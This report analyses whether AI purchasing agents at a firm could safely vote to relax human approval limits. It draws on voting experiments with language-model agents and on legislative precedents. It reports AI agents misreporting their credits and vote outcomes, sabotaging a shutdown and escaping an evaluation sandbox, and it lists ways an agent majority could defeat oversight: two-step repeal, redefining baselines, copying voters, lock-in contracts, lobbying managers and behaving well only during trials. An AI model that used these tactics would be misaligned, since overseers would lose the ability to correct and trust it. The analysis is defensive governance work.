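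This suggests a better motion than a flat $100,000 limit. The agents could place any order of up to $100,000 without approval if the firm can cancel it free of charge for five days, and approvers would read it during that time. A fake supplier would not honour a cancellation, so the firm should also withhold payment until the five days are over.

The weakness of this approach is that it rates actions one at a time. Every order might be easy to cancel on its own, but if the firm has dismissed its approvers, nobody is left to decide which orders to cancel. So a rule that allows only reversible actions can itself be hard to reverse. Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested their framework on a working system.

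### Requirements the firm can test

A promise to restore oversight is of little use unless someone can check it. If one unit in the earlier example is worth $5,000, a safe relaxation saves $50,000 a quarter. Undoing the relaxation should then cost no more than $50,000, because above that amount waiting is the better choice.

| Requirement | What the firm promises | How managers check it |
|---|---|---|
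| Retained staff | Five people who can approve orders and review some every week | Count the people and the orders they read |
| Rehearsed restoration | Two days of full approvals each quarter | See whether approvers clear 120 orders a day and catch planted forgeries |
| Time limit | Full approvals return within two working days | Start the rehearsal without warning and time it |
| Cost cap | Undoing costs at most $50,000 | Add up hiring, cancellation fees and delays |

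The firm can keep all five approvers and still benefit from the higher limit, because the savings in this example come from shorter delays, not lower wages. The approvers can read the same orders after the agents have placed them, which keeps them in practice without holding up production and makes the firm more likely to notice a problem. If the firm can't afford to review every order, one approver could read 24 orders a day, a fifth of the total, with all five taking turns.

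*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends similar controls. It warns that overseers may eventually lose the skills and knowledge they need, so it advises organisations to reserve a share of decisions for people. It also recommends giving reviewers the authority to switch a system to manual operation, and planting known errors among the items awaiting approval to measure how many the reviewers catch.

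A rehearsal takes about 60 hours of the approvers' time each quarter, and it can detect only a large loss of skill. If approvers caught 16 of 20 planted forgeries before the relaxation and 12 of 20 now, the difference could easily be due to chance. The Polish study needed more than 1,400 patients to detect a fall of six percentage points, and even then the estimate was imprecise. The firm could pool results from several quarters, but by then much of the skill might be gone. The weekly reviews protect skill better than the rehearsal does, because they help prevent the loss.

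The cost cap also has to apply to the agents' contracts, since every year-long agreement the firm can't leave makes the exemption more expensive to undo. The firm could require that any contract under the exemption allow cancellation within thirty days. The ordering software would keep a running total of cancellation fees, and once the total reached the cap, further orders above $10,000 would need approval again.

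If the firm fails a rehearsal, ending the relaxation at once could bring back the queue of 720 orders, but continuing as before would let the problem get worse. The managers could lower the limit in steps, first to $50,000, while they hire and train more approvers. The first rehearsal should take place within a month of the relaxation, while the people who used to approve orders still work at the firm and remember how.

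### A model paused and partly restored

In 2026 OpenAI withdrew an AI model's freedom to act and later restored part of it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was built for long tasks and had been approved for limited internal use. OpenAI paused access after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured. Before restoring limited access, the company turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's behaviour on long tasks, added monitoring that follows a whole series of actions, and gave users more ability to see and control what the model was doing.

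OpenAI restored a more closely supervised version of the earlier arrangement. The purchasing managers could do the same after a problem with the $100,000 limit, for instance by trying $50,000 with a random check of one order in five. The OpenAI case also supports the assumption that some faults appear only in use. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, so testing must be combined with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

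The case is weaker evidence that withdrawing a relaxation will be easy elsewhere. Few people were using the model, so the pause probably disrupted little, and the company could decide on it without a vote by the agents. A firm whose production line has run for two years on orders placed without human approval would find a pause much harder. The account also comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting the pause as a success.

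### Irrevocable power

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude addresses the extreme case, in which people give AI systems power they can't take back. Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as trust in them grows, but it considers granting them irrevocable power over high-stakes matters a much larger step. It thinks this step calls for extreme caution and wants to avoid it for now wherever possible. It also worries that people could take it by accident.

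This is a statement of one company's intentions and doesn't bind the firms that use its models, but the concern about accidents is well founded. The purchasing firm might keep a contract that lets it switch off all two hundred agents on any day, but if none of its staff know how to buy packaging, the managers will hesitate to use it. The contract and the rule book wouldn't show that anything had changed. A rehearsal would, because the firm would have to get through two days of orders with people approving them.

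## How AI agents have voted in experiments

Several of the arguments above depend on guesses about how AI agents vote. One guess is that the two hundred purchasing agents share blind spots, would vote 190 to 10 for a higher limit and would give the same answer two weeks later. Researchers have recently let language models write and vote on rules, so we can now compare these guesses with some evidence.

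No published experiment seems to have asked AI agents to vote on weakening human oversight, though work in such a new field is easy to miss. There is indirect evidence from three 2026 studies, in which agents voted on taxes, fishing limits, penalties and the removal of fellow agents. These votes show how readily agents approve rule changes, what sways them and how much they disagree with one another, but not how often they would choose to have less supervision.

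### Five towns of ten agents

*Emergence World* ran five simulated towns for fifteen days, each with ten agents that had the same jobs, rules and starting resources. In four of the towns, a single model controlled all ten agents, with a different model in each town. The fifth town mixed the four models. A proposal passed once 70% of all agents supported it, counting its proposer. An administrator, also a language model, then carried it out, which could mean amending the constitution, adding a software tool or deleting an agent.

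| Model | Agents alive at the end | Votes in favour | Articles added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 98% | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Between 55% and 85% | 12 |
| All four models | 3 | Around 55% | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | High, on few proposals | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | No votes | 0 |

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals. On the first day they passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactive agents and a rule that public research claims must be testable. They agreed this often even though every agent's prompt included an instruction not to vote for everything, the constitution required independent judgment, and one agent's job was to provoke conflict whenever the others agreed too easily.

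The 98% may overstate their agreement. A proposal passed automatically once six agents besides the proposer had voted for it, so the views of up to three others may not have been counted. But if those agents were as favourable as the ones who voted, and each decided independently, about 99% of proposals would have passed even if 90% approval had been required. A firm whose agents voted like this would gain almost nothing by requiring a larger majority.

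The researchers call any approval rate above 85% a rubber stamp, but they had no independent measure of the proposals' quality, so they couldn't tell whether agents voted yes out of habit or because the proposals were good.

In the other towns, the Grok agents fought, stole and died out within days. The GPT-5-mini agents also died, without voting on any of the proposals before them. Agents in the mixed town voted the most, but their proposals often fell short of the 70% needed to pass. The Gemini agents survived and kept legislating, though they committed crimes throughout.

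These figures come from one representative run of each town. The researchers ran each town several times and found similar outcomes but different numbers, so the 98% shouldn't be treated as a property of Claude models. They also used cheaper models rather than each company's best.

None of the reported votes concerned human oversight, but the study bears on whether managers can trust what agents tell them. The Claude agents did not punch, steal or commit arson, but the researchers confirmed 18 messages in which an agent claimed to have no credits while the ledger showed that it had some. The messages came from a handful of episodes, because a claim sent to five agents counted as five messages. In the mixed town, one agent announced that an article of the constitution was in force when the others had rejected it. Thirty-seven hours after a proposal failed, another agent said it had passed.

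Agents that never break an explicit rule can still give a false report of how an exemption is working. This is one more reason for the purchasing managers to check the agents' reports against the order records and to read the current limit from the ordering software.

### Penalties that nobody enforces

*Internal vs. External* compared rules that agents adopted by vote with rules that an automated search found for them. Six agents, all running on the model GPT-OSS-120B, played one of three games: gathering resources on a grid, contributing to a shared pool, or trading. When the agents set their own rules, they started with none and could amend them by simple majority every ten turns. The automated search tested and revised sets of rules in simulation, keeping those that scored well. The agents then had to follow the best set and could not change it.

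In thirty runs with voting, no agent proposed that agents pay to punish one another. The search did find such a rule for the pool game. In that game, each player received ten tokens a round and could put them into a pool, which grew by half before the players shared it equally. Under this rule, players spent one token to punish anyone who had contributed fewer than ten, and the punished player lost three.

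The voting agents were open to some penalties. In 29 of the 30 runs, they adopted administrative ones, such as an automatic deduction for contributing too little. But no software carried out these penalties, so each agent could decide whether to comply.

Purchasing agents could do the same in good faith. They might ask for the $100,000 limit and promise that any agent caught splitting an order will automatically lose its right to buy. The managers should check that the ordering software actually removes that right before they count the promise as a safeguard. The experiment is also a reason not to let agents police an exemption they benefit from, although one model playing three games is weak evidence for a general rule.

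The researchers think the missing punishment explains much of the difference in results. In the pool game, the search's rules scored 0.472 on a combined measure of productivity, survival and conflict, compared with 0.376 for the agents' own rules and 0.336 for no rules. Punishment may have contributed less than they suggest. The paper's appendix measures conflict in that game by tokens spent on punishment and reports none in any run. The threat of punishment may have been enough, or the instruction to contribute ten tokens may have worked by itself.

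The agents' own rules did better than the search's when conditions changed. The researchers altered the game so that the pool shrank by a quarter, which made contributing wasteful. The search's rules, which still called for everyone to contribute ten tokens, scored 0.477, compared with 0.536 for the agents' rules and 0.513 for no rules. This supports letting agents propose changes, because they may notice that a check has become useless before the people who wrote it do.

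In the trading game, a software overseer removed the trader with the least progress every ten rounds. In one run, the agents adopted a rule that made any trader with a five-round average of at least 80% "exempt from elimination regardless of being the lowest performer". If the overseer had been a person, the rule would have relaxed human oversight by limiting when that person could remove an agent.

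The rule's stated purpose was to make traders meet their goals, and it introduced warnings and penalties for those who didn't, so it would be a mistake to read it as an attempt to escape supervision. Because the paper prints only one adopted set of rules for each game, it is unclear how often agents wrote exemptions like this.

The exemption had no effect because the overseer's program did not apply the agents' rules. It kept removing traders, and two of the six survived, as in every other run. The purchasing firm is more exposed because its ordering software does apply the rules the agents adopt. AgentCity avoids the problem by keeping the supervision rules in contracts that agents can't change.

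### Voting to remove a member

Rehm gave agents a harsher choice in the GovSim-SelfGovern experiment. Five agents share a fishery for up to twelve rounds, and each needs seven tons of fish a round to survive. After fishing, they can propose laws written as short computer programs. Software runs each program on a copy of the game and shows voters its immediate effects before they decide. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round.

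The lake has three versions. The richest can sustain a catch of 50 tons a round, well above the 35 that the five agents need. The poorest eventually sustains only 28, enough for four agents, so the group must then live on savings, remove a member or let someone starve. Rehm tested eight models, with a single model playing all five agents in each game.

Making laws seemed to help in the rich version. All twelve rounds passed without starvation in 75% of games with laws and 52.5% of games without them, though the difference could be due to chance once Rehm corrected for the number of tests. In the poorest version, the figures were 2.5% with laws and 0% without. The agents often proposed laws to remove members, but they voted these proposals down.

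These agents were much harder to persuade than the Claude agents in *Emergence World*. They passed about a quarter of their 2,171 proposals, but only 1.6% of those whose preview named an agent for removal. The overall pass rate ranged from 15% for Mistral Large 3 to 80% for GPT-5.4 Mini, excluding one model that proposed only nine laws. In the poorest version, turning on extended reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers, raised the rate from 24% to 62%. A firm that upgrades its model or changes one setting could therefore end up with agents that vote very differently.

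#### The same law, now or later

Removal laws passed more often when they depended on a condition that didn't yet hold in the game, such as a very low fish stock. In those cases, the preview showed nobody leaving. These laws might also have differed from other removal laws in other ways, so Rehm tested the effect directly.

The test used a law from one of the games that removes any agent that can't feed itself once the stock falls to a certain level. If Rehm set that level above the current stock, the removal was immediate and the preview named the agent. If he set it lower, the removal was deferred until a future crisis. The eight models cast 2,400 ballots on five versions of the law, and 2,382 were usable. They supported the removal on 8% of ballots when it was immediate and the agent was named, and on 55% when it was deferred.

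These are shares of individual ballots, so they don't show how often a group would pass the law. The effect on a group's decision could be larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected the immediate removal on all 60 of its ballots and approved the deferred removal on all 60. Five agents running on that model would go from unanimous rejection to unanimous approval.

About two-thirds of the voters mentioned the removal when they explained their votes on the deferred version, so most had not missed it. Showing them the full program instead of a summary lowered support for both versions, to 4% for the immediate removal and 35% for the deferred one, but the gap remained. A warning that named the future victim reduced support for the deferred removal to 33%, still four times the support for the immediate one.

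A follow-up separated the effect of the delay from the effect of the name.

| Share of ballots in favour | Agent not named | Agent named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal at once | 15% | 9% |
| Removal deferred | 55% | 33% |

Deferring a removal raised support for it whether or not the ballot named anyone. Naming an agent mainly lowered that agent's own support. Agents voted for their own deferred removal on 54% of ballots that named nobody and on 15% of ballots that named them. Support for removing another agent fell only from 56% to 51% when the ballot named that agent.

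#### What this means for waiting periods

A waiting period meant to restrain a firm's agents could lead them to send more motions to the managers if agents approve measures more readily when the effects are further off. The firm would then have to rely on the managers' power to refuse those motions.

The analogy with oversight is loose, however, because a deferred removal in Rehm's experiment might never happen, whereas the $100,000 limit would definitely start on 15 March. Agents passed 66 deferred-removal laws across all the games, and a removal followed in the same game in only 24 cases. A voter could reasonably accept a small chance of losing a member while refusing a certain loss.

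The motives differ too. Removing a member hurts one of the voters, whereas the purchasing agents expect the higher limit to help them do their work. A delay would postpone that benefit, which could make them less likely to vote for one. Nobody has tested which effect would be stronger.

A motion for a higher limit may resemble the deferred removal even if it takes effect the same afternoon, because the harm it can cause is remote. A forged supplier record might never appear, and the ballot can't show when it would or who would lose money. To make the harm less remote, the managers could attach a preview that applies the new limit to last quarter's orders, adds one forged record and shows the loss in dollars. Rehm's warning recovered only about half of the gap, so a good preview can't replace human approval.

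#### One sentence can change the vote

In a separate test, Rehm kept a removal law fixed and added a short note to the prompt. Without a note, voters accepted their own removal on 34% of ballots when the lake could feed only four agents. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and one telling agents to put their own survival first cut it to 2.5%. The duty note also endorsed hard choices and promised a reward, so Rehm treats the result as an upper limit on the effect of framing.

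Whoever writes the prompt can therefore strongly influence the result. If the purchasing agents' prompt emphasizes late deliveries, a vote for the higher limit may reflect little more than that emphasis. The managers should write any ballot on oversight, and they could run it with several wordings, because a result that flips with the wording is poor evidence about the motion.

Support for removing another agent fell from 50% to 22.5% with a note that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, none of which the law on the ballot had. A note that the removed agent would not survive for long reduced support only to about 40%. Agents might likewise be less willing to approve a relaxation of oversight if the ballot states what evidence is required and shows that it is missing. But more than a fifth of the ballots still supported a removal that broke the stated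 procedure, so the requirement has to be enforced in the software as well as stated in the prompt.

An agent's stated concerns are a poor predictor of its vote. Voters reported a moral cost on more than 90% of ballots under every note, including many on which they approved the removal. Even if agents logged many thoughtful reservations about the $100,000 limit, they may not have come close to rejecting it.

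Rehm also cites work by Potter and colleagues in which models sabotaged an operator's attempt to shut down another model, even though they had nothing material to lose. If purchasing agents behaved that way, a motion to make shutdown harder could attract votes for reasons unrelated to slow approvals.

### Why a second vote adds little

It is possible to calculate how much shared mistakes weaken a large vote. Suppose the managers give the agents a set of test motions with known right answers, and each agent gets 20% of them wrong. If the errors were independent, two given agents would both be wrong on 4% of the motions. If they are both wrong on 12%, their errors have a correlation of

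ρ = (0.12 − 0.2²) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5.

At a correlation of 0, the managers cannot predict one agent's errors from another's, while at 1 all the agents fail on the same motions.

Statisticians use a simple formula to convert a group of correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones. With n independent voters, the variance of the average vote, a measure of how much chance affects it, is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single vote. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting this equal to σ²/k and solving for k gives the effective number of voters:

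k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

One hundred voters with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as 100/50.5, or about two.

| Voters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 200 | 200 | 67 | 9.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 400 | 400 | 80 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

However many agents vote, the effective number of voters never exceeds 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between them. Even a correlation of 0.1, which would be hard to notice in daily work, reduces the effective number for two hundred agents to fewer than ten.

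The formula describes how much the average vote varies, not how often the majority is wrong. Suppose each agent follows a shared judgment about 71% of the time and otherwise decides independently, and that the shared judgment and the independent decisions are each wrong on 20% of motions. This produces a correlation of 0.5. When the shared judgment is wrong, about 153 of the two hundred agents vote the wrong way, compared with about 12 when it is right. The majority is therefore wrong on 20% of motions, exactly as often as a single agent, whereas with independent errors it would almost never be wrong. Yet a vote of 153 to 47 would look decisive to the managers and clear a 70% threshold.

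A second vote from each agent is like adding another two hundred voters, which at a correlation of 0.5 raises the effective number of independent voters from 1.990 to 1.995. The real gain would probably be smaller, because an agent is more likely to repeat its own mistake than to share another agent's. In his test with added notes, Rehm gave each model every ballot five times. With extended reasoning off, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 cast the same vote all five times on every version of the ballot, so their four repeat votes added no information. Mistral Large 3 cast the same vote all five times on 96% of the versions.

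Agents at work would vary more than that, because they would have different roles, memories and recent orders. The Claude agents in *Emergence World* differed in all these ways and still voted in favour 98% of the time. This suggests that giving agents different jobs may not produce much dissent, though it doesn't establish that their errors are highly correlated, since nobody knows which votes were errors.

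Using a second model should help more. Suppose the firm divides the two hundred agents equally between two developers' models. If errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each half and 0.2 between the halves, the effective number rises from 2.0 to 2.8. If errors were uncorrelated between the halves, it would reach 4.0. These correlations are invented, and 0.2 is optimistic for some kinds of mistake. For example, deferral made seven of Rehm's eight models more willing to approve the removal, and those seven came from four developers.

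The same formula applies to the managers. Five managers with a correlation of 0.3 count as about 2.3 independent voters, slightly more than two hundred agents with a correlation of 0.5. They may also know things that aren't in the agents' logs, such as a rumour about a supplier. But if all five rely on one summary written by the agents, their errors will correlate with each other's and with the agents'. At least one of them should look at the order records before reading the summary.

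The firm could measure much of this itself. It could write fifty test motions, have managers plant a flaw in half of them, and have the agents vote on two versions of each, one taking effect immediately and the other after fourteen days. The results would show how often the agents approve a harmful relaxation, whether a delay makes them more willing to approve one, and how often they make the same mistakes. Fifty motions would give only rough estimates, and agents might vote differently if they recognised the ballots as tests. Even so, the test would directly measure how agents vote on relaxing human oversight, which none of the three studies did.

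## Ways an agent majority could defeat these rules, and the provisions that answer them

The purchasing agents could follow every procedure described so far and still end up with less oversight than the managers intended. They might vote to abolish expiry dates before asking for a higher limit, or create enough new agents to win a close vote. They wouldn't need to conspire, because agents that honestly consider a check useless will tend to favour whatever procedure removes it.

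Agents can also act outside the rules. According to the testing organisation METR, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 during a security evaluation that was supposed to isolate them. Voting rules constrain agents only if other controls, such as restricted access to passwords and networks, already limit what the agents can do.

### Repealing the expiry rule first

If the rule book ends every relaxation after ninety days but the agents can amend that rule by ordinary majority, they could repeal it on Monday and adopt a permanent $100,000 limit on Tuesday without breaking any rule.

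In *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990, chapter *Omnipotence and Immutability*), the philosopher Peter Suber distinguishes a clause that protects another rule from a clause that also protects itself. The US constitution says that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, but it doesn't say that deleting this rule requires the same consent. An ordinary amendment might therefore delete the rule, and a later one could take away a state's equal vote. Suber generally treats a clause that doesn't mention itself as open to ordinary repeal, though lawyers could argue that this one protects itself by implication.

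New Mexico's attorney general took the same view in 1970. The state's constitution lets only a convention change one section of its amendment procedure, but he advised that an ordinary amendment could repeal that restriction. Attempts to repeal it failed in 1965, 1970 and 1971, according to Suber's *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*. The restriction survived because the repeals did not get enough votes, so a similar one would give little protection to a firm whose agents vote 190 to 10.

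New South Wales drafted its rule better. Its parliament could abolish the upper house only after a referendum, and could repeal the referendum requirement only after another referendum. When the parliament tried to act without a referendum, the courts blocked it.

Britain's Parliament Act 1911 let the House of Commons pass most bills without the House of Lords' consent after a two-year delay. In 1949 the Commons used that procedure to cut the delay itself to one year, although the Lords had rejected the change. Opponents of a ban on hunting with dogs, which the Commons had passed under the shorter delay, later challenged the 1949 Act in court, as the House of Lords Library's *The Parliament Act 1949* (2005) describes. Nine judges unanimously upheld the Act in 2005, partly because nothing in the 1911 Act prevented the Commons from using the procedure to amend that Act.

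The 1911 Act does not let the Commons extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years without the Lords' consent. The judges disagreed about whether the Commons could first remove that limit without the Lords and then extend its own life. Lord Bingham thought it could, while Lord Nicholls and Lord Hope thought the limit must also forbid reaching the same result in two steps. Lord Nicholls's reading is better suited to a safeguard, but the firm shouldn't depend on anyone reading its rules generously. Its rules should explicitly require human approval for any motion to change the expiry rule, the waiting period, the definition of a relaxation or this requirement itself.

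The end date should also be in a separate expiry rule that the agents can't edit. If the firm puts the date in the $100,000 rule, an amendment to that rule can change the date too. Statutes usually do contain their own end dates. Suber's *Amendment by Sunset Clause* points out that the clause ending a statute then expires with it, leaving no rule in force to establish that the statute has ended, though courts ignore this puzzle.

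AI voters make it easier to repeal a safeguard in two steps, first removing the rule that protects it and then the safeguard itself, because they can vote so quickly. The British government needed two years to shorten the House of Lords' power to delay bills, because the bill that did so was subject to the old delay. Two hundred agents could pass both motions within hours. But software can reject every forbidden amendment without a court case.

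The remaining danger is that people stop applying the rule. Suber argues that law ultimately depends on what citizens and officials accept, so even a clause that forbids its own repeal can be repealed if they accept the repeal. In 1970, New Mexico's legislature proposed eight constitutional amendments, although two attorneys general had concluded that it could propose them only in odd-numbered years. The attorney general doubted that a court would strike them down once voters had approved them. If the managers let the agents ignore an end date once or twice, the sunset clause may stop constraining the agents even though it remains in the rule book.

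### Changing the yardstick

Agents may also avoid the rules by changing what counts as a relaxation. In the best-known human precedent, the US Congress twice passed large tax cuts with end dates and later made most of them permanent.

The end dates came from a budget rule. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but a procedure called reconciliation lets a simple majority pass tax and spending bills. The Byrd rule lets senators object to provisions that don't belong in such a bill, including those that would increase deficits beyond the years the budget plan covers, usually ten. According to Ballotpedia's *Budget reconciliation process in U.S. Congress*, the vice president, as presiding officer, rules on the objection with advice from the Senate parliamentarian, and 60% of the Senate must agree to overturn the ruling.

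In 2001 Congress used this procedure to pass tax cuts that would end after 2010, so that they wouldn't add to deficits in later years. It extended them for two years in December 2010 and made most of them permanent in January 2013. In 2017 Congress used reconciliation again, and most of the new cuts for individuals were due to end after 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Tax Provisions in P.L. 119-21, the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* reports that a reconciliation law of 4 July 2025 extended or modified many of the 2017 provisions. Congress did not make this extension temporary, and a summary of the law by the Senate Finance Committee's Republican staff (2025) lists the lower tax rates under permanent relief.

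The budget rule that had forced Congress to add end dates should also have applied to permanent tax cuts. Costs are usually measured against current law, under which the 2017 cuts would end on schedule, so continuing them costs money. On that basis, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Senate's bill would cost $3.3 trillion over ten years. The Senate's Republican majority instead used a "current policy baseline", which assumed that the cuts would continue anyway, so making them permanent appeared to cost nothing, as Washington Examiner's *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ tax bill clears Senate after GOP rebellion* (2025) explains.

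The chair of the Senate Budget Committee, who supported the bill, decided which baseline to use. In the Congressional Record (2025), the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer accuses him of taking the Senate down "this fact-free road". Senators voted 53 to 47 to reject an amendment to stop the bill from increasing the deficit compared with current law, according to a list of votes by the accounting firm EY (2025). The bill then passed on the vice president's tie-breaking vote. American Action Forum's *A Closer Look at CBO’s Score of the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) reports an official estimate that the final law will add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years, before interest.

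Either baseline is defensible on its own. Budget forecasts already assume that some expiring spending programmes will continue, and taxpayers experience the end of a tax cut as a tax rise. The problem is switching from one baseline to the other. In 2017 the end date kept the cost of later years out of the count, and in 2025 the new baseline treated those years as free, so Congress never had to count the cost of continuing the cuts under the budget rule that had produced the end date.

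The purchasing agents could do the same at the first renewal. Because another ninety days would leave the $100,000 limit then in force unchanged, they could file the renewal as a neutral motion, which needs no approval and no end date. But the renewal would still be a tenfold relaxation of the original $10,000 limit. The firm therefore has to compare every motion with the original baseline, and treat any change to the baseline or the definitions as a relaxation in itself.

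Amending an unprotected rule can also change a protected one. In 1964 New Mexico's voters amended a section of the state constitution to restrict what the legislature could consider in even-numbered years. One attorney general held that this had also changed the protected section on constitutional amendments, although his successor disagreed. In the purchasing firm, the approval rule may say that "a manager" must approve large orders, while a staffing rule defines who is a manager. If the agents can amend the staffing rule to include an AI supervisor, they can remove the need for human approval without amending the approval rule.

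AI voters are much better placed than legislators to find gaps in these rules. If the agents can run the classification software privately, they could test thousands of wordings overnight and file one that passes. The software should log every attempt and show the log to the person who reviews the classification.

### Bundled renewals and emergencies

The 2025 tax law also shows how bundling can get a renewal passed. It raised the government's debt limit by $5 trillion, paid for border security and changed Medicaid. A senator who wanted the border money but not the permanent tax cuts had to vote on both together. British MPs faced the same difficulty with the motion to continue all the temporary coronavirus powers together.

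Agents can bundle proposals effortlessly, and they don't tire of renewal votes as managers do. They could combine the $100,000 limit with a fix for a late-payment problem that everyone wants solved. Holding a separate ballot for each relaxation and capping the number of renewals would address this. Software can enforce both requirements, which makes bundling easier to prevent among agents than in a legislature. Managers could still vote yes on five separate ballots out of habit, though the cap on renewals limits how long that can continue.

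An emergency can justify postponing an end date. The British Parliament elected in 1935 sat until 1945 because it postponed the next election by a year five times during the Second World War. The war was a good reason, and each postponement needed the agreement of the House of Lords under the exception in the 1911 Act. The purchasing agents' emergencies would be harder to judge, because the agents would write most of the reports that a production line was about to stop, and their own ordering decisions might have helped cause the shortage.

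The managers can check a claim of emergency against the approval queue and the stock records, which is easier than judging a threat of war. They still shouldn't let an emergency shorten a waiting period or postpone an expiry date. They can approve urgent orders one at a time instead, but they might approve hundreds this way without reading them, so the next review should count these approvals.

### Adding voters

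South Africa's 1909 constitution protected both the equal status of English and Dutch and the right of some non-white citizens to vote. Changing either protection required two-thirds of both houses of parliament sitting together, and so did changing the requirement itself. In 1952 the courts enforced this rule and stopped the government from removing the voting protection by simple majorities. The government then packed parliament with supporters until it had the two-thirds it needed, which the rule did not prevent because it didn't control who sat in parliament.

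AI voters make this route far easier. Suppose 90 of the two hundred agents support a motion and 110 oppose it. Copying one supporter 21 times produces a majority of 111 to 110. Reaching 60% would take 75 copies, and 80% would take 350. South Africa's government had to find people and give them seats, while a firm can start 350 copies of an agent in minutes. The result may be the same even if the firm adds the copies only because its business is growing.

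It isn't obvious how a rule of one vote per agent would prevent copying from adding votes. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, separates the task of linking an agent to a responsible human from the harder task of telling one agent from another. Twenty copies of a program that share a memory could count as one agent or twenty. The paper also points out that every agent needs computing power to run. The firm could therefore give votes to fixed shares of its computing budget, so that copies of an agent would have to share its vote.

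A simpler defence is to make the number of votes matter less. The managers should control the list of voting agents, and a majority vote should guarantee only that the managers read the motion. Extra copies of the same model add almost no evidence because their errors are closely correlated. But a vote of 440 to 110 might still impress a manager more than one of 90 to 110, so the ballot report should show how many voters joined since the last vote. Managers should also check who has left, because retiring 21 opponents would turn a 90 to 110 defeat into a 90 to 89 majority.

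### Making the old limit expensive to restore

By 2025, the American tax cuts had been in force for more than seven years, and letting them lapse would have meant a tax increase of $4.5 trillion. Few legislators wanted to vote for that, whatever they thought of the original cuts. A relaxation of oversight can likewise become permanent in practice if ending it would hurt people who had no part in adopting it.

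Agents can produce this effect faster than taxpayers did, because they sign the contracts. In the last week of a ninety-day term, they could commit the firm to a year of purchases that depend on the higher limit, perhaps only because suppliers offer a discount for longer agreements. The cap on restoration costs limits these commitments. If cancelling each contract costs $9,000, five contracts fit under a $50,000 cap, and the software would send a sixth to a human before the agents could sign it. The cap doesn't count costs that don't appear in a contract, such as those that arise because production staff have come to expect same-day delivery or approvers have lost their skill.

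### Influencing the people who decide

Most of these provisions leave the final decision to people, so agents that want a relaxation will have to persuade them. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) examines this problem in a mathematical model of one AI agent governed by a group of people. People who benefit from the agent pay into a fund to let it run, and people it harms pay into a fund to stop it. The agent has no money and cannot contribute to either. If support exceeds opposition by a set margin, the agent gets a licence for a fixed amount of computing power until a fixed date. Outside experts set a safety ceiling that no amount of support can raise.

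The model counts broad support more heavily than rich support. It adds the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the sum, so contributions c₁, c₂ and so on produce support of

S = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)².

Five people who pay 4 each produce support of (5 × 2)² = 100. One opponent who pays 36 produces opposition of only 36, so the agent can run even though its opponent paid more than its supporters combined.

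This formula limits the power of money but increases the agent's reward for persuading new supporters. With only three supporters paying 4 each, support would be (3 × 2)² = 36, equal to the opposition, and the agent wouldn't run. If the agent persuaded two more people to pay 4 each, support would rise by 64. That is more than three times the increase of about 20 if one existing supporter paid the additional 8 instead.

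Chandra and colleagues call this manipulation the central open problem of their design. An agent could argue its case directly, create the appearance of public support, or build a good reputation with the people who will later judge it. They suggest basing liability on verified outcomes instead of opinion, separating the agent's daily work from its governance, and having a stop order trigger a pause with a fair hearing instead of an instant shutdown. They acknowledge that these measures limit manipulation but don't solve the problem. Their paper proves several results about how people would contribute under its assumptions, but it reports no experiments with real people or agents.

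The purchasing firm's position is worse in one respect, because two hundred agents deal with five managers every day. Human reviewers are already vulnerable to one-sided information. Members of Congress, for example, relied on incomplete and sometimes misleading accounts when they debated counter-terrorism laws. Agents can also write a different argument for each manager and keep pressing it indefinitely. However, the firm can record everything the agents write, whereas it couldn't record a human lobbyist's conversation with a manager over lunch.

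The firm should allow the agents one written case for each motion, sent in the same words to all five managers and the auditor. While the motion is pending, the agents' other messages to the managers should cover only the orders. The auditor should take figures from the order records, and the firm shouldn't pay managers according to how fast orders move. Even with these rules, a manager who has had three months of helpful, accurate messages from the agents will probably trust them more when the motion arrives, and sometimes that trust will be justified.

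### Behaving well until the review

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some emitted up to forty times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The tests measured the cars accurately, but only under conditions the software could detect.

The purchasing agents could behave better during a trial because they know from the rule book when it ends. They might also do so without intending to deceive, for instance if their trial instructions tell them to take extra care. In either case, the managers would approve a permanent limit based on evidence that stopped applying when the trial ended. Chandra and colleagues identify an agent's past behaviour as one of the strongest influences on what people believe about it, which gives a capable agent a reason to behave well while people are watching.

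Their own design may add to this problem, because an agent needs more net support to start than to continue. This gap prevents the agent from repeatedly stopping and starting when opinion is close to the margin, but it also means that after a good first period, the agent could lose some supporters and keep running. A rule that requires more votes at each renewal has the opposite effect, because agents have to keep earning the exemption.

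Repeated expiry dates help for the same reason, since every term is another trial. The danger is greatest when the managers make the limit permanent, so they should keep sampling orders after that, at times the agents can't predict. Suppose the agents place 600 exempt orders a quarter and start making a serious mistake on 2% of them. If reviewers recognise the mistakes they see, a random sample of 60 orders would catch at least one about 70% of the time, and a sample of 120 about 91% of the time.

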